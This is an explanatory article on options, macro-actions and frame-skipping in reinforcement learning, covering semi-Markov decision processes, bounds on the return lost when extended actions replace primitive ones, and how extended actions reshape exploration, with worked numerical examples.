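# Temporally extended actions in reinforcement learning and the policies an agent explores

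## Options, semi-Markov decision processes and explored behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step, the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. In the standard formulation, every action lasts one time step. A designer can also give the agent actions that last longer, such as "go to the door" or "repeat this move ten times", usually in the hope that it will learn faster. These extended actions change which behaviours the agent tries while it learns, and in some setups they make certain behaviours impossible.

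### The decision problem in single steps

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, if a newcomer to a city is learning to walk from a flat to the railway station, each street corner is a state, walking one block north, south, east or west is an action, and arriving at the station earns a reward of 1. Each of these actions is a primitive action, which means it lasts a single time step.

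A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. For example, it might assign the action "go east" to the bakery. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step after the first. If γ is 0.9, a station three blocks away yields a return of 0.81 and a station ten blocks away about 0.39, so shorter routes have higher returns. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

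Q-learning finds such a policy without a model of the environment. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), and after each step it moves the entry for the state and action it just tried slightly towards the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the new state. The agent updates only the entries for actions it tries, so it must sometimes take actions that look inferior. The simplest way to do this is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks at random from all available actions with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. With ε at 0.1, the newcomer follows the best-known direction at about nine corners in ten and picks a direction at random at the other.

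### From stored plans to options

Longer actions were first used in artificial intelligence to shorten searches in planning. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, described a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Its planner, STRIPS, searched for a sequence of operators that would reach a stated goal. The system then replaced the particular rooms and boxes in the plan with variables and stored the result, so that a later search could use all or part of the plan as a single "macro action". Korf's *Macro-Operators* (1985) reduced the idea to a sequence of primitive operators and applied it to puzzles such as Rubik's Cube, where it is hard to solve one part without disturbing another that is already solved.

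A fixed sequence of moves works on a Rubik's Cube because each turn has a certain outcome, but it is less reliable for a robot that may slip or find a door stuck. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* (1993) warned that where outcomes are uncertain, an agent cannot execute macro-operators "ballistically", that is, start them and let them run. If each block of a walk goes as intended with probability 0.9, a fixed sequence of ten blocks goes entirely as intended only about a third of the time. Fikes and colleagues had already addressed this problem by storing each plan in a table that listed the conditions every step relied on, so that a supervising program could check during execution which part of the plan still applied.

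Reinforcement learning researchers replaced the fixed sequence with a policy that responds to the state at every step. Precup and her co-authors (1997) still called these policies "macro actions". Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998) used the word "option" in a technical report, *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, and the field now uses the definition from the journal version (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), still uses that definition as the main formalism for hierarchical agents, in which a higher policy picks extended actions and a lower one carries them out.

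An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- an internal policy, which selects primitive actions while the option runs;
- a termination function, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Sutton and colleagues use opening a door as their standard example. The agent can start the option only where there is a door, the internal policy has it reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and the option stops once the door is open. For the newcomer, "walk to the river" is an option. The newcomer can start it anywhere on the north bank, takes the downhill street at every corner, and stops at the water. A primitive action is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

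A macro-action, by contrast, is a fixed sequence of primitive actions, such as three blocks south and then two blocks east, that the agent carries out without looking at the state in between. If a street is closed, the option "walk to the river" goes around the obstruction, provided its internal policy covers the corners on the detour, while the macro-action makes the same five moves wherever they lead. But Randløv argued in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* that part of the state information could sometimes be a distraction. Her example was a cyclist about to fall, who has to forget where the bicycle is relative to the destination and run through a sequence of balancing movements.

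Older papers use the term "macro-action" more loosely. *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning* (McGovern, Sutton and Fagg, 1997) and *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013, first appeared in 1998) both use it for policies that respond to the state, which are now called options.

### How options turn an MDP into an SMDP

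An agent with options needs a policy over options, a rule for choosing the next option when the last one ends. Usually each option runs until its termination function stops it, an arrangement known as call-and-return. The newcomer would then choose an option at the flat and again at the river, but not at the corners between them. Sutton and colleagues also analysed agents that interrupt an option partway.

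The time between decisions now varies. It may be one block or fourteen, and a decision problem with that property is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). Sutton and colleagues prove that for any MDP and any fixed set of options, the decision process of an agent that chooses only among those options and runs each one to its end is an SMDP. They prove this by checking each part of the definition. An SMDP requires states, actions and, for each state-action pair, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time it takes to get there. The MDP supplies the states, and the options serve as the actions. The expected reward and the joint distribution are well defined because the environment responds only to the current state and primitive action, and because an option's own decisions depend on nothing that happened before it started. The starting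 state and the option together therefore determine the probabilities of everything up to the moment the option ends.

Since the result is an SMDP, learning methods for SMDPs apply to it. Suppose the agent starts option o in state s, and the option runs for k steps and stops in state s′. The agent first adds up the discounted reward it collected on the way:

r = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

It then updates its estimate for the option:

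Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The maximum runs over the options o′ available in s′, and α is the step size, which sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. When k is 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the walk to the river takes four blocks, the newcomer passes a café worth 0.5 on the second block, and the best estimate at the river is 0.8. With γ at 0.9, r is 0.45 and the discounted value of the river is 0.9⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.525, for a total of about 0.975. If the old estimate was 0.5 and α is 0.1, the new one is about 0.547.

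The factor γᵏ discounts for the time the option takes, so a slow option and a quick one that end in the same place receive different values. The update also treats the option as a single unit, changing only the entry for starting this option at the flat and leaving the entries for the corners on the way unchanged. Sutton and colleagues developed other methods that do learn from parts of an option's execution.

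Under conditions much like those for ordinary Q-learning, the estimates converge to the best return an agent can get by selecting only from the given options. This can be less than the best return in the underlying MDP.

### Augmentation and replacement

Whether the two differ depends first on whether the agent keeps its primitive actions. The designer can add extended actions to the primitive ones (augmentation) or use them to replace some or all of the primitive ones (replacement). Hauskrecht and colleagues compare these approaches for planning, where the agent already has a model of the environment and computes a policy from it. Their "augmented MDP" guarantees an optimal solution because every primitive action is still available. Their "reduced MDP", which has only extended actions, is generally quicker to solve but doesn't guarantee an optimal solution, and the quality of its solution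 depends on which extended actions the designer supplied.

Augmenting the action set with extended actions gives the agent more choices to evaluate in every state, and the extra computation is not always worthwhile. Hauskrecht and colleagues report a proof that if the planner starts from estimates that are too high everywhere, adding extended actions can never reduce the number of iterations it needs and may increase it.

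Klissarov and colleagues use doors to illustrate what an agent can lose when options replace its primitive actions. An agent with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't need to learn the motor control involved. On ordinary doors, this is purely an advantage. But if a door is stuck and opens only with a push and a jiggle, the rigid skill may fail. An agent that can act only through the skill cannot produce the movement needed, regardless of the reward behind the door.

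### Expressible, explored and learned

Expressible policies, explored behaviour and the learned policy are easily confused in discussions of extended actions. A policy is expressible if the agent can produce it by choosing among the available actions. Explored behaviour consists of the sequences of primitive actions that the agent samples during training. The learned policy is the one the agent has when training stops. Changing the set of actions can affect any of these without affecting the others in the same way.

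The set of policies an agent can express depends only on its action set. Any policy over options produces a sequence of primitive actions when it runs, and Sutton and colleagues call the rule that generates this sequence the flat policy. Under a flat policy, an agent may act differently in the same state depending on which option it is running. For example, an agent with its hand above a cup closes its fingers if it is running "pick up" and opens them if it is running "put down". Adding options to a full set of primitive actions can therefore produce behaviours that no fixed rule from states to primitive actions would generate. It does not increase the highest attainable return, since primitive actions alone already achieve it.

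Adding a temporally extended action can greatly change the behaviour an agent explores. An agent that chooses uniformly at random among four one-step moves on a large open grid has about a one-in-a-million chance of going right ten times in a row. If the macro-action "right ten times" is added as a fifth choice, the agent makes that journey about once in every five decisions. The chance that its first ten steps all go left drops from about one in a million to about one in ten million. The agent can still take every route, but most routes are now less likely. McGovern and colleagues measured a similar shift with random walks on a small grid. With only primitive actions, the agent visited all squares equally often. When they added options that ran in a straight line to the nearest wall or obstacle, the agent spent most of its time along the edges, even though it still had all its original moves.

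Options also change how often an agent explores. An ε-greedy agent chooses at random with probability ε at each decision, and an agent whose options last ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions as one with primitive actions. With ε at 0.1, it chooses at random about once in a hundred time steps instead of once in ten. Sutton and colleagues suspected that this reduced exploration was why their agents with options kept an advantage over ordinary Q-learning throughout one experiment. Each random choice also lasts longer, because it commits the agent to a whole option.

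When options replace primitive actions, the agent may find reward sooner even though it can express fewer policies. In a small grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave one agent only options for walking to doorways and placed the goal in the middle of a room. This agent reached the goal much faster than the agent with primitive actions, even in the first episode, but ended up with a worse policy. It had no option for walking to the goal, so the best it could do was move between doorways and sometimes reach the goal by chance. Klissarov and colleagues regard a similar tradeoff as typical of hierarchical agents, which tend to learn from less experience but perform slightly worse in the end.

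Options can also change the learned policy without changing exploration. McGovern and colleagues showed this by training two learners on the same random walk, which used both primitive actions and options. One learner updated values only for primitive actions, and the other also applied the k-step update to the options. After the walk had reached the goal three times, the first learner had non-zero values in only three squares and no basis for choosing an action at the start. The second already had a complete route from start to goal, because one update to an option's value had carried information about the goal across many squares.

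McGovern and colleagues judged both effects significant in their example and thought the effect on learning was larger. That ranking comes from one empty grid with a single reward and options that run straight to the walls. It also depends on the agent moving at random regardless of what it has learned. In ordinary training, an agent acts on its estimates, so its behaviour changes as they improve and it collects different experience. The two effects therefore influence each other.

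## Proofs about which behaviours an action set rules out

Adding extended actions to a complete set of primitive actions cannot rule out any policy, because the agent can always ignore the extended ones. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) therefore put the value lost by adding them at zero in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*.

Replacing the primitive actions carries no such guarantee. Let V(s) be the best expected return from state s with primitive actions, and W(s) the best expected return for an agent that may choose only from a restricted set. The difference V(s) − W(s) is the expected return lost to the restriction, and it depends on the task as well as on the set. The doorway options of Sutton and colleagues fell short when the goal was in the middle of a room. They lost no return when the goal was a doorway, and planning with them then produced a complete and optimal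 policy in two iterations.

### Counting action sequences

An agent with four primitive actions (up, down, left and right) and twelve steps has 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible action sequences. If it must repeat each chosen action for four steps, it chooses only three times, which leaves 4³ = 64 sequences, or one in 262,144. These are the sequences that change direction only after the fourth or eighth step, if at all.

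This count overstates the loss because many sequences lead to the same place. On an open grid where every move succeeds, twelve free steps can end on 169 different cells, and three held moves can end on 16. Walls change these figures because an agent that walks into a wall stays there for the rest of the hold, so it can stop on cells where it could not stop on an open grid.

An action set can also allow every sequence of primitive actions but prevent the agent from reacting to what it sees along the way. With four primitive actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 macro-actions of four steps. An agent that has all of them and picks three in a row can produce each of the 16,777,216 possible 12-step sequences, but it cannot react to anything that happens while a macro-action runs. Suppose one of two gates is open, with equal probability, and the agent sees which one after its first step. It earns a reward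 of 1 if it walks through the open gate within the next three steps. An agent using primitive actions earns the reward every time, while an agent using a four-step macro-action earns it half the time because it commits to a gate before seeing which is open.

The difference appears when we count plans instead of sequences. A plan for the agent with primitive actions specifies a first move and a separate three-step continuation for each gate, so there are 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 plans. The agent with macro-actions has 256. In a deterministic environment the extra plans would not help, because an agent that knows its starting state can predict everything it would see.

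### The price of inertia

Programs that play Atari console games commonly choose an action from one video frame and repeat it over the next few frames without looking at them. Kalyanakrishnan, Aravindan and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, put an upper limit on what this habit can cost. They start from a single repetition. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q(s, aa) be the expected return for taking a twice, whatever happens in between, and acting optimally from the third step on. The price of inertia, Δ, is the largest difference between the two over all states and actions:

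Δ = max [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, aa) ]

For an agent that must hold every action for d steps, the cost of exclusion in any state then satisfies

V(s) − W(s) ≤ Δ × (1 − γᵈ⁻¹) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ) ]

The result assumes a fixed d and a discount factor γ below 1. When d is 1, the right-hand side is zero, as it should be. When γ is 0.9, the factor multiplying Δ is about 5.3 for two-step holds and 7.9 for four-step holds, and it approaches 10 as the holds grow longer.

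The proof considers an agent that picks the optimal action at each decision and then holds it for d steps. Each repetition reduces the return by at most Δ, discounted for when it occurs, so one hold reduces it by at most Δ(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻²). Summing the discounted losses over all decisions multiplies this amount by 1/(1 − γᵈ), which gives the bound. The best policy with held actions does at least as well as this one, so the bound applies to it too. The definition of Δ has to cover poor actions as well as good ones, because an action that was optimal at the start of a hold may be wrong two steps later.

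In the newcomer's walk to the station, small losses from repeating actions can add up to the entire return. Let the streets form an endless grid, with the reward of 1 and the γ of 0.9 as before. The most harmful repetition carries the newcomer from one block away to two blocks away, which lowers the return from 0.9 to 0.729, so Δ is 0.171. Suppose the newcomer starts one block west and one block south of the station and must always walk two blocks at a time. Each walk changes one of the two distances by two, so both stay odd and the newcomer never arrives. The loss is the entire return of 0.9, which equals the bound. For holds of four blocks, the true loss is still 0.9, but the bound rises to about 1.35, more than any return in this problem.

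Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that the bound cannot be improved in general. For every positive Δ, every hold of at least two steps and every discount factor below 1, they construct an MDP in which the loss equals the bound. They expect the bound to be loose in most practical tasks.

They also show that Δ stays small in a large class of tasks. If the environment is deterministic and the agent can reverse every action, Δ is at most four times the largest possible reward per step, however far ahead the agent looks, because an unwanted repetition wastes only two steps, one out and one back. The newcomer's streets have this property. But Δ is defined for an agent that can act freely after the unwanted step, whereas the newcomer can correct one overshoot only by making another.

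Δ can be large when a mistake is irreversible or heavily penalised. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues built a grid containing pits and raised Δ from 2.13 to 10.12 and then 55.26 by increasing the penalty for falling in. In all three versions, the computed loss grew with every increase in d. The optimal routes with and without holds differed most near the pits, which are harder to avoid when the agent holds each action for three steps.

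An agent that learns its policy may nevertheless do better with holds. If its estimates of the action values are off by at most e, the policy that always picks the highest estimate loses up to 2eγ/(1 − γ). With holds of d steps, γᵈ replaces γ here. At γ = 0.9, holds of four steps lower the limit from 18e to about 3.8e. This loss is measured from the best policy with held actions, so the loss from excluding other policies must be added to it. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues conclude that an intermediate d probably gives the smallest total when Δ is small and the estimates are poor. Both terms are upper limits, so we can use them to show that holding may help, but not to find the best d. In the grid with pits, Q-learning with deliberately coarse estimates got its best results with d above 1, even though the best attainable return fell with every increase in d.

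### Decisions only at the borders of regions

The bound for held actions applies to one rigid kind of replacement. Hauskrecht and colleagues analysed options that respond to the state but let the agent choose between them in only a few states. They divide the state space into regions, such as the rooms of a maze, and each option is a policy for one region that runs until the agent leaves it. The agent makes decisions only at the border states between regions, so the planner can drop the interior states from the problem.

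To produce an option for a room, Hauskrecht and colleagues attach an estimated value to each exit and solve the room as a small MDP of its own. Suppose every region has at least one option that they built from estimates within ε of the true value V at all its exits. Then, at every border state,

V(s) − W(s) ≤ 2εγ / (1 − γ)

The error counts twice because the agent may overrate the exit it chooses by ε and underrate a better one by ε. If every option lasts at least k steps, the bound tightens to 2εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first bound on the loss is 1.8, and the second is about 0.11 when k = 10.

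The assumption is demanding because accurate exit values are a large part of the solution. Hauskrecht and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knew the value function would already have solved the decision problem. They suggest that a designer who knows only the range of the exit values cover it with evenly spaced guesses and produce an option for every combination of guesses across a room's exits. If the values lie between 0 and 10 and the guesses are one unit apart, a room with two exits needs about 100 options and a room with four exits about 10,000.

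Their less computationally intensive method supplies one option for each exit and another for staying in the room. It includes no option for leaving by whichever exit is nearest. If the agent heads for the left door but slips until it is beside the right one, it turns round and walks back, even when both doors are equally good.

Hauskrecht and colleagues tested this small set on a maze of 121 cells and 11 rooms, where it produced nearly optimal policies. They then moved the goal to 25 random positions in each of three mazes and restored the primitive actions in the parts of the maze that the change affected. The average expected cost was higher than when planning with primitive actions throughout, by 1 per cent in the smallest maze, 14 per cent in the middle one and 8 per cent in the largest. The rooms in these mazes suit the method, and they leave open how to find good options for other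 kinds of problem.

Abel and colleagues asked more generally which replacements keep a near-optimal policy available. Their agent uses a state abstraction φ, a function that groups states. If each room is one group, the agent chooses its next option knowing only which room it is in. An option is φ-relative if it can start anywhere in one group and ends as soon as the agent leaves that group. Once the groups are fixed, the designer chooses only the options' internal policies, which still respond to the exact state. Abel and colleagues prove that, for any finite MDP, each of four conditions on the options is sufficient to preserve near-optimal behaviour, and that a fifth is necessary. They extend the guarantee to hierarchies with several levels under additional assumptions about how the levels fit together.

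The geometric sum in the proof for held actions also gives a simple sufficient condition for limiting the loss. Suppose that in every state where the agent must choose, at least one available option loses at most ε compared with optimal behaviour, if the agent acts optimally after that option ends. If every option lasts at least k steps, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γᵏ). With ε at 0.05, γ at 0.9 and k at 5, that is about 0.12. This bound does not depend on how many sequences the set excludes. A set can lose nothing even if it allows only one course of action in each state, and a set that excludes very few sequences can lose everything. Options that always follow the optimal policy would be ideal by this standard, but Abel and colleagues note that they are hard to obtain.

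### Policies that fit a partial program

A designer can also restrict behaviour directly, by writing part of the policy as a program and leaving the agent to learn the rest. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, call such a program a hierarchy of abstract machines. A machine's states are of four types. An action state executes a primitive action, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, and a stop state returns control to the caller. A choice state offers several ways to continue, and the agent learns which is best.

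The smallest example is a machine that repeatedly chooses right or down. Over twelve steps, it allows 2¹² = 4,096 of the 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible action sequences and rules out every policy that ever goes up or left. The main example is a program for a maze of hallways with about 3,600 states. At each intersection or corner, the agent chooses one of four directions. When it meets an obstacle in a hallway, it chooses between two ways of backing away and two ways of following the wall. Lower-level machines carry out the movement.

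Parr and Russell prove that for any MDP and any such program, there is a smaller decision process whose optimal policy is the best one that the program permits in the original MDP. They first pair each state of the program with each state of the environment, which gives another MDP. They then remove the pairs in which the program allows only one action, which are most of them. The remaining pairs, called choice states, form a semi-Markov decision process. A version of Q-learning that updates only at choice states converges to this optimum under suitable conditions on exploration and step size.

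Unlike the bounds above, this guarantee identifies the best permitted policy but does not limit how far that policy falls short of V. The shortfall depends on the program. Parr and Russell point out that their wall-following machine gets trapped by obstacles that are concave in the direction of travel. If a program offered the agent nothing else, the policy that is optimal in the sense of the theorem would get trapped too.

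The restriction helped in Parr and Russell's maze. Ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level that the restricted learner reached after 270,000. After 20,000,000, it still had not matched the restricted learner's best performance, so it had not found any better policies that the program excluded. Parr and Russell attribute the gain to the knowledge of the maze they had written into the program.

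### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

An agent can also miss the best policy that a hierarchy permits. Thomas Dietterich, who developed the MAXQ method for learning a hierarchy of subtasks, distinguished two kinds of optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy consistent with the hierarchy earns a higher return on the whole task, which is the standard in Parr and Russell's theorem. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

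Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step and has to solve the subtask "leave the room" and then the subtask "walk to the goal". The room has two doors. The left door is two steps away, and the goal lies eight steps beyond it. The right door is four steps away, and the goal lies three steps beyond that. The best policy for leaving the room takes the left door, so the recursively optimal policy needs ten steps. The hierarchically optimal policy takes the right door and needs seven. Suppose the agent could also reach the goal in five steps through a window, but neither subtask permits climbing through it. The optimal policy without the subtask restrictions then needs five steps.

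The action set excludes only the five-step route. It can express the seven-step route, but the agent doesn't learn it because the subtask's objective includes only the steps to a door. Exit values like those Hauskrecht and colleagues use correct this. If the subtask also adds eight to the count for leaving by the left door and three for leaving by the right, the totals become ten and seven, and the agent learns to go right. The corrected subtask is specific to this goal, whereas a policy that takes the nearest door can be reused for any goal.

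### Interrupting an option

Some of the behaviours that replacement excludes are missing only because the agent has to finish each option it starts. Without this requirement, at every step the agent can compare the expected return for continuing its current option with that for stopping and letting its policy over options choose again. It may stop if stopping has the higher expected return. Sutton and colleagues prove in their interruption theorem that the resulting policy is at least as good as the original in every state, and strictly better in every state from which the agent has some chance of interrupting an option.

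The proof starts with an agent that interrupts only its current option and then returns to the original policy. The agent behaves as before until it switches, and it switches only when doing so gives a higher expected return, so its expected return cannot fall. Repeating the argument for each later option extends the result to an agent that interrupts throughout. The theorem holds for any MDP and any set of options, but it requires the true values of the original policy, so an agent using learned estimates may switch when it should not.

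Sutton and colleagues illustrate the gain from interrupting options with an agent that crosses a plane in steps of 0.01. The agent can choose only among seven options, each of which leads straight to a different landmark and is available only within a certain distance of it. The best policy that completes every option takes 600 steps to reach the goal. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one and needs only 474 steps. The optimum with primitive actions is 425 steps, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 extra steps.

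In a second example, the agent pushes a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. It has one option that brings the mass to rest at position 1, and another that brings it to rest at position 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. If the agent completes the first option before starting the second, it brakes almost to a standstill halfway and takes over 200 steps. If it can interrupt the first option, it passes the halfway point at speed and finishes in 121 steps.

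Interruption lets the agent build courses of action from fragments of its options. If the agent that holds each of four moves for four steps may switch after any step, all 16,777,216 sequences are available again, because each hold begins with a different primitive action. However, it must observe the state during the hold to know when to switch, and the frame-skipping agents that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues analyse do not.

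An agent cannot make a move that none of its available options would make. In the four-room grid, each cell inside a room has two doorway options, and each prescribes one direction, so an agent with only those options can attempt at most two of the four moves there, however often it switches between them. The stuck door that Klissarov and colleagues describe stays shut if no option's internal policy includes the jiggle needed to open it. Interrupting options can also bring back a behaviour that a designer deliberately left out, if parts of the permitted options combine to produce it.

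### Options as a form of memory

An agent with options may act differently in the same state depending on which option it is running. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor of five cells and have to walk to the left end, then straight to the right end. It has to go left from the middle cell the first time and right the second time, so a fixed rule that assigns one action to each cell cannot produce this walk. A rule that assigns fixed probabilities to the actions in each cell can produce it occasionally. The middle cell and the cell to its left each require a left move first and a right move later. The rule produces that combination at most a quarter of the time in each cell, so the whole walk succeeds at most one time in sixteen.

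With the options "walk to the left end" and "walk to the right end", the agent makes this walk every time. It picks the first option in the middle and the second at the left end. Its policy over options needs no memory either, because the running option records which way the agent is heading. Similarly, in the regions of Hauskrecht and colleagues, the agent's action in a given cell depends on the border state through which it entered the room.

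An agent with primitive actions and memory could make the same walk, so options are only one way to provide the memory it requires. If these two options replace the primitive actions and the agent completes each option it starts, it can now patrol the corridor from end to end but can no longer turn round in the middle.

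## Proofs about how extended actions shift exploration

An agent that keeps its primitive actions can still produce every action sequence, but adding a macro-action changes how often it produces each one. For a very short episode, we can calculate the whole change by hand.

### One macro-action in a four-step episode

Suppose an episode lasts four steps and the agent chooses between L and R with equal probability at each step. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences, and each has probability 1/16 = 0.0625.

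Now add the macro-action RR. Whenever the agent has to choose, it picks L, R or RR with probability 1/3 each. If it picks RR with only one step left, the episode ends after the first R. Let f(k) be the probability that the agent fills the last k steps entirely with R, starting from a fresh choice. With one step left, R and RR both work, so f(1) = 2/3. With more steps left, choosing R leaves k − 1 steps to fill and choosing RR leaves k − 2:

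f(k) = f(k − 1)/3 + f(k − 2)/3

Since f(0) = 1, this gives f(2) = 5/9, f(3) = 11/27 and f(4) = 26/81, or about 0.321. RRRR is now five times as likely as before. RLRL never has two Rs in a row, so the agent can produce it only with four single-step choices. Its probability is (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, or about 0.012, a fifth of what it was. The same method gives the probabilities of all 16 sequences:

| Probability | Sequences |
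|---|---|
| 26/81 | RRRR |
| 11/81 | LRRR |
| 8/81 | RRLR |
| 7/81 | RRRL |
| 5/81 | LLRR, RLRR |
| 4/81 | LRRL, RRLL |
| 2/81 | LLLR, LRLR, RLLR |
| 1/81 | LLLL, LLRL, LRLL, RLLL, RLRL |

The original probability of 1/16 is slightly more than 5/81, so four sequences became more likely and twelve became less likely. If LL and RR replace the primitive actions, the agent makes only two choices. RRRR, RRLL, LLRR and LLLL each have probability 1/4, and the other twelve sequences, including RLRL, have probability 0.

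Whether the macro-action RR helps depends on which sequence earns the reward. If it is RRRR, adding RR cuts the average wait for the first reward from 16 episodes to about 3. If it is RLRL, adding RR raises the wait to 81 episodes.

The agent's probabilities of producing the 16 sequences add up to 1, so they average 1/16. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of their logarithms is at most ln(1/16) = −2.77, and it reaches that value only if all 16 probabilities are equal. If each sequence is equally likely to be the one the agent needs, adding RR lowers the average logarithm to −3.28 and raises the average wait from 16 episodes to about 39, because it makes the probabilities unequal. With only LL and RR, the average logarithm is minus infinity, because the agent never finds twelve of the sequences. Adding all four two-step macro-actions (LL, LR, RL and RR) avoids the loss by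 leaving every sequence at 1/16, but no action set can raise the average logarithm above −2.77.

### Exploration difficulty and learning difficulty

In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) apply similar reasoning to deterministic problems with a single goal state, where the agent earns a reward only for reaching it. They call extended actions "skills". In their analysis, a skill started in a given state always produces the same primitive actions, so the term covers macro-actions and deterministic options. The agent can still use all its primitive actions.

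The proofs use separate measures for exploration and learning. Exploration difficulty is the average of −log q(s) over starting states s, where q(s) is the probability that an agent choosing uniformly at random reaches the goal from s. The agent stops with a small probability δ before each choice, which acts as a time limit. If there are A actions, a solution that takes k choices contributes ((1 − δ)/A)ᵏ to q(s), and an extended action counts as one choice.

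The expected number of random episodes before the first success is 1/q(s), so exploration difficulty is the logarithm of a typical waiting time. Averaging the logarithms gives less weight to the hardest starting states than averaging the waiting times would. Li and colleagues prefer to average the logarithms because an agent that has solved the easy starting states usually solves the harder ones sooner. This average also matched their experiments better, with three exceptions on one puzzle.

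Learning difficulty is the number of actions multiplied by the average number of choices in a shortest solution. It applies to an agent that already has experience of every action in every state and only has to work out their values. In each pass through this experience, information about the goal moves back by one choice. A starting state four choices from the goal therefore needs four passes, and each pass updates the value of every action in every state.

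We can apply both measures to the four-step example by treating each sequence as the code of a separate lock that jams at the first wrong move. With only L and R, and with δ = 0, the exploration difficulty is ln 16 = 2.77 and the learning difficulty is 2 × 4 = 8. Adding RR shortens the average solution from 4 choices to about 3.4 but increases the number of actions to three, so the learning difficulty rises to about 10.3. If the only lock that matters is RRRR, adding RR shortens the solution to two choices and the learning difficulty falls from 8 to 6.

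### Compressible solutions

A macro-action is useful if it occurs in many of the solutions the agent needs. Li and colleagues express this through incompressibility, which compares the shortest possible description of the solutions with the length of writing them out one primitive action at a time:

incompressibility = max over ε of [ H − log((1 − ε)/ε) ] / [ d × log(A/(1 − ε)) ]

H is the entropy of the solutions, the average number of bits needed to specify which solution a starting state requires (with logarithms to base 2). A is the number of primitive actions, and d is the average length of the shortest solutions in primitive actions. The terms in ε, a number between 0 and 1, account for marking where a solution ends. Without them, the measure is H divided by d log A. It is 0 if there is only one starting state, because nothing needs specifying, and it approaches 1 if the solutions are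 long and look like random strings of actions.

In some problems, no sequence of actions solves two different starting states. The Rubik's Cube is an example, because every turn can be undone. For these problems, Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much any set of macro-actions can reduce the learning difficulty. If the set increases the number of actions from A to B, then

new difficulty / old difficulty ≥ (B log A) / (A log B) × incompressibility

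The first factor grows with the number of macro-actions, since every additional action means more updates. The reported incompressibility of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, which has three primitive actions in the experiments, is about 0.81. By this formula, one macro-action can reduce the learning difficulty by at most 15 per cent, and three by at most about 1 per cent. Four or more increase it, whichever sequences the designer picks. With four primitive actions, a corollary implies that even one macro-action harms learning if the incompressibility is above about 0.944.

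Options that respond to the state can avoid this limit. For example, "go right until you hit a wall" solves starting states at different distances from the wall with the same choice, so the agent has fewer distinct solutions to distinguish between. The general form of the bound uses the entropy of the solutions when they are written with extended actions, and that entropy falls when different starting states come to share a solution. If one option solves every starting state, the entropy is 0 and the learning difficulty equals the number of primitive actions plus one.

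The corresponding limit on exploration difficulty is

new exploration difficulty ≥ H(p) − log( D × (1 − δ)/δ )

H(p) is the entropy of the starting states, which no action set can change. D, the solution density, is the sum over all starting states of the probability that a random sequence of choices solves that state, with the sequence's length set by the stopping probability δ. With macro-actions in a problem where no sequence solves two starting states, D is at most 1, for the same reason that the 16 probabilities in the four-step example add up to 1. The agent can make some solutions more likely only by making others less likely. Options that respond to the state can raise D above 1 because one sequence of choices may solve many starting states. Li and colleagues also show that, in finite problems with a large enough δ, some set of extended actions comes as close to the bound as desired.

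Both limits assume a deterministic environment. Li and colleagues extend them to environments with random outcomes by modifying the definitions, but describe those results as preliminary.

### Exploration gains and learning losses

Dividing the bound on exploration difficulty by the difficulty with primitive actions gives a limit that again depends on incompressibility but has no factor penalising a larger action set. Li and colleagues conclude that extended actions are better suited to improving exploration than to improving learning from stored experience.

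A weaker limit allows larger gains but doesn't show that they occur, so the paper adds a construction in which they do. The agent has a large number of extended actions. From each starting state, a certain share of these lead straight to the goal and the rest return the agent to where it was. The paper sets the shares so that random choices solve each starting state about as often as its importance requires. Every starting state is now one choice from the goal, but the agent has to evaluate a huge number of actions to find that choice. The paper proves that if solutions are incompressible enough, some set of extended actions makes exploration easier and learning harder in the same problem.

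The construction requires a solution to every starting state in advance, so it is not a practical way to design options. McGovern and colleagues also found the opposite ranking in their empty grid, where options helped learning more than exploration. The difference comes partly from what each study measured. McGovern and colleagues measured how far information about the goal had spread after a few successes, and long options spread it quickly. Li and colleagues' measure of learning difficulty assumes repeated passes over every state and action, so each extra action requires more updates.

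### Problems where every macro-action hurts

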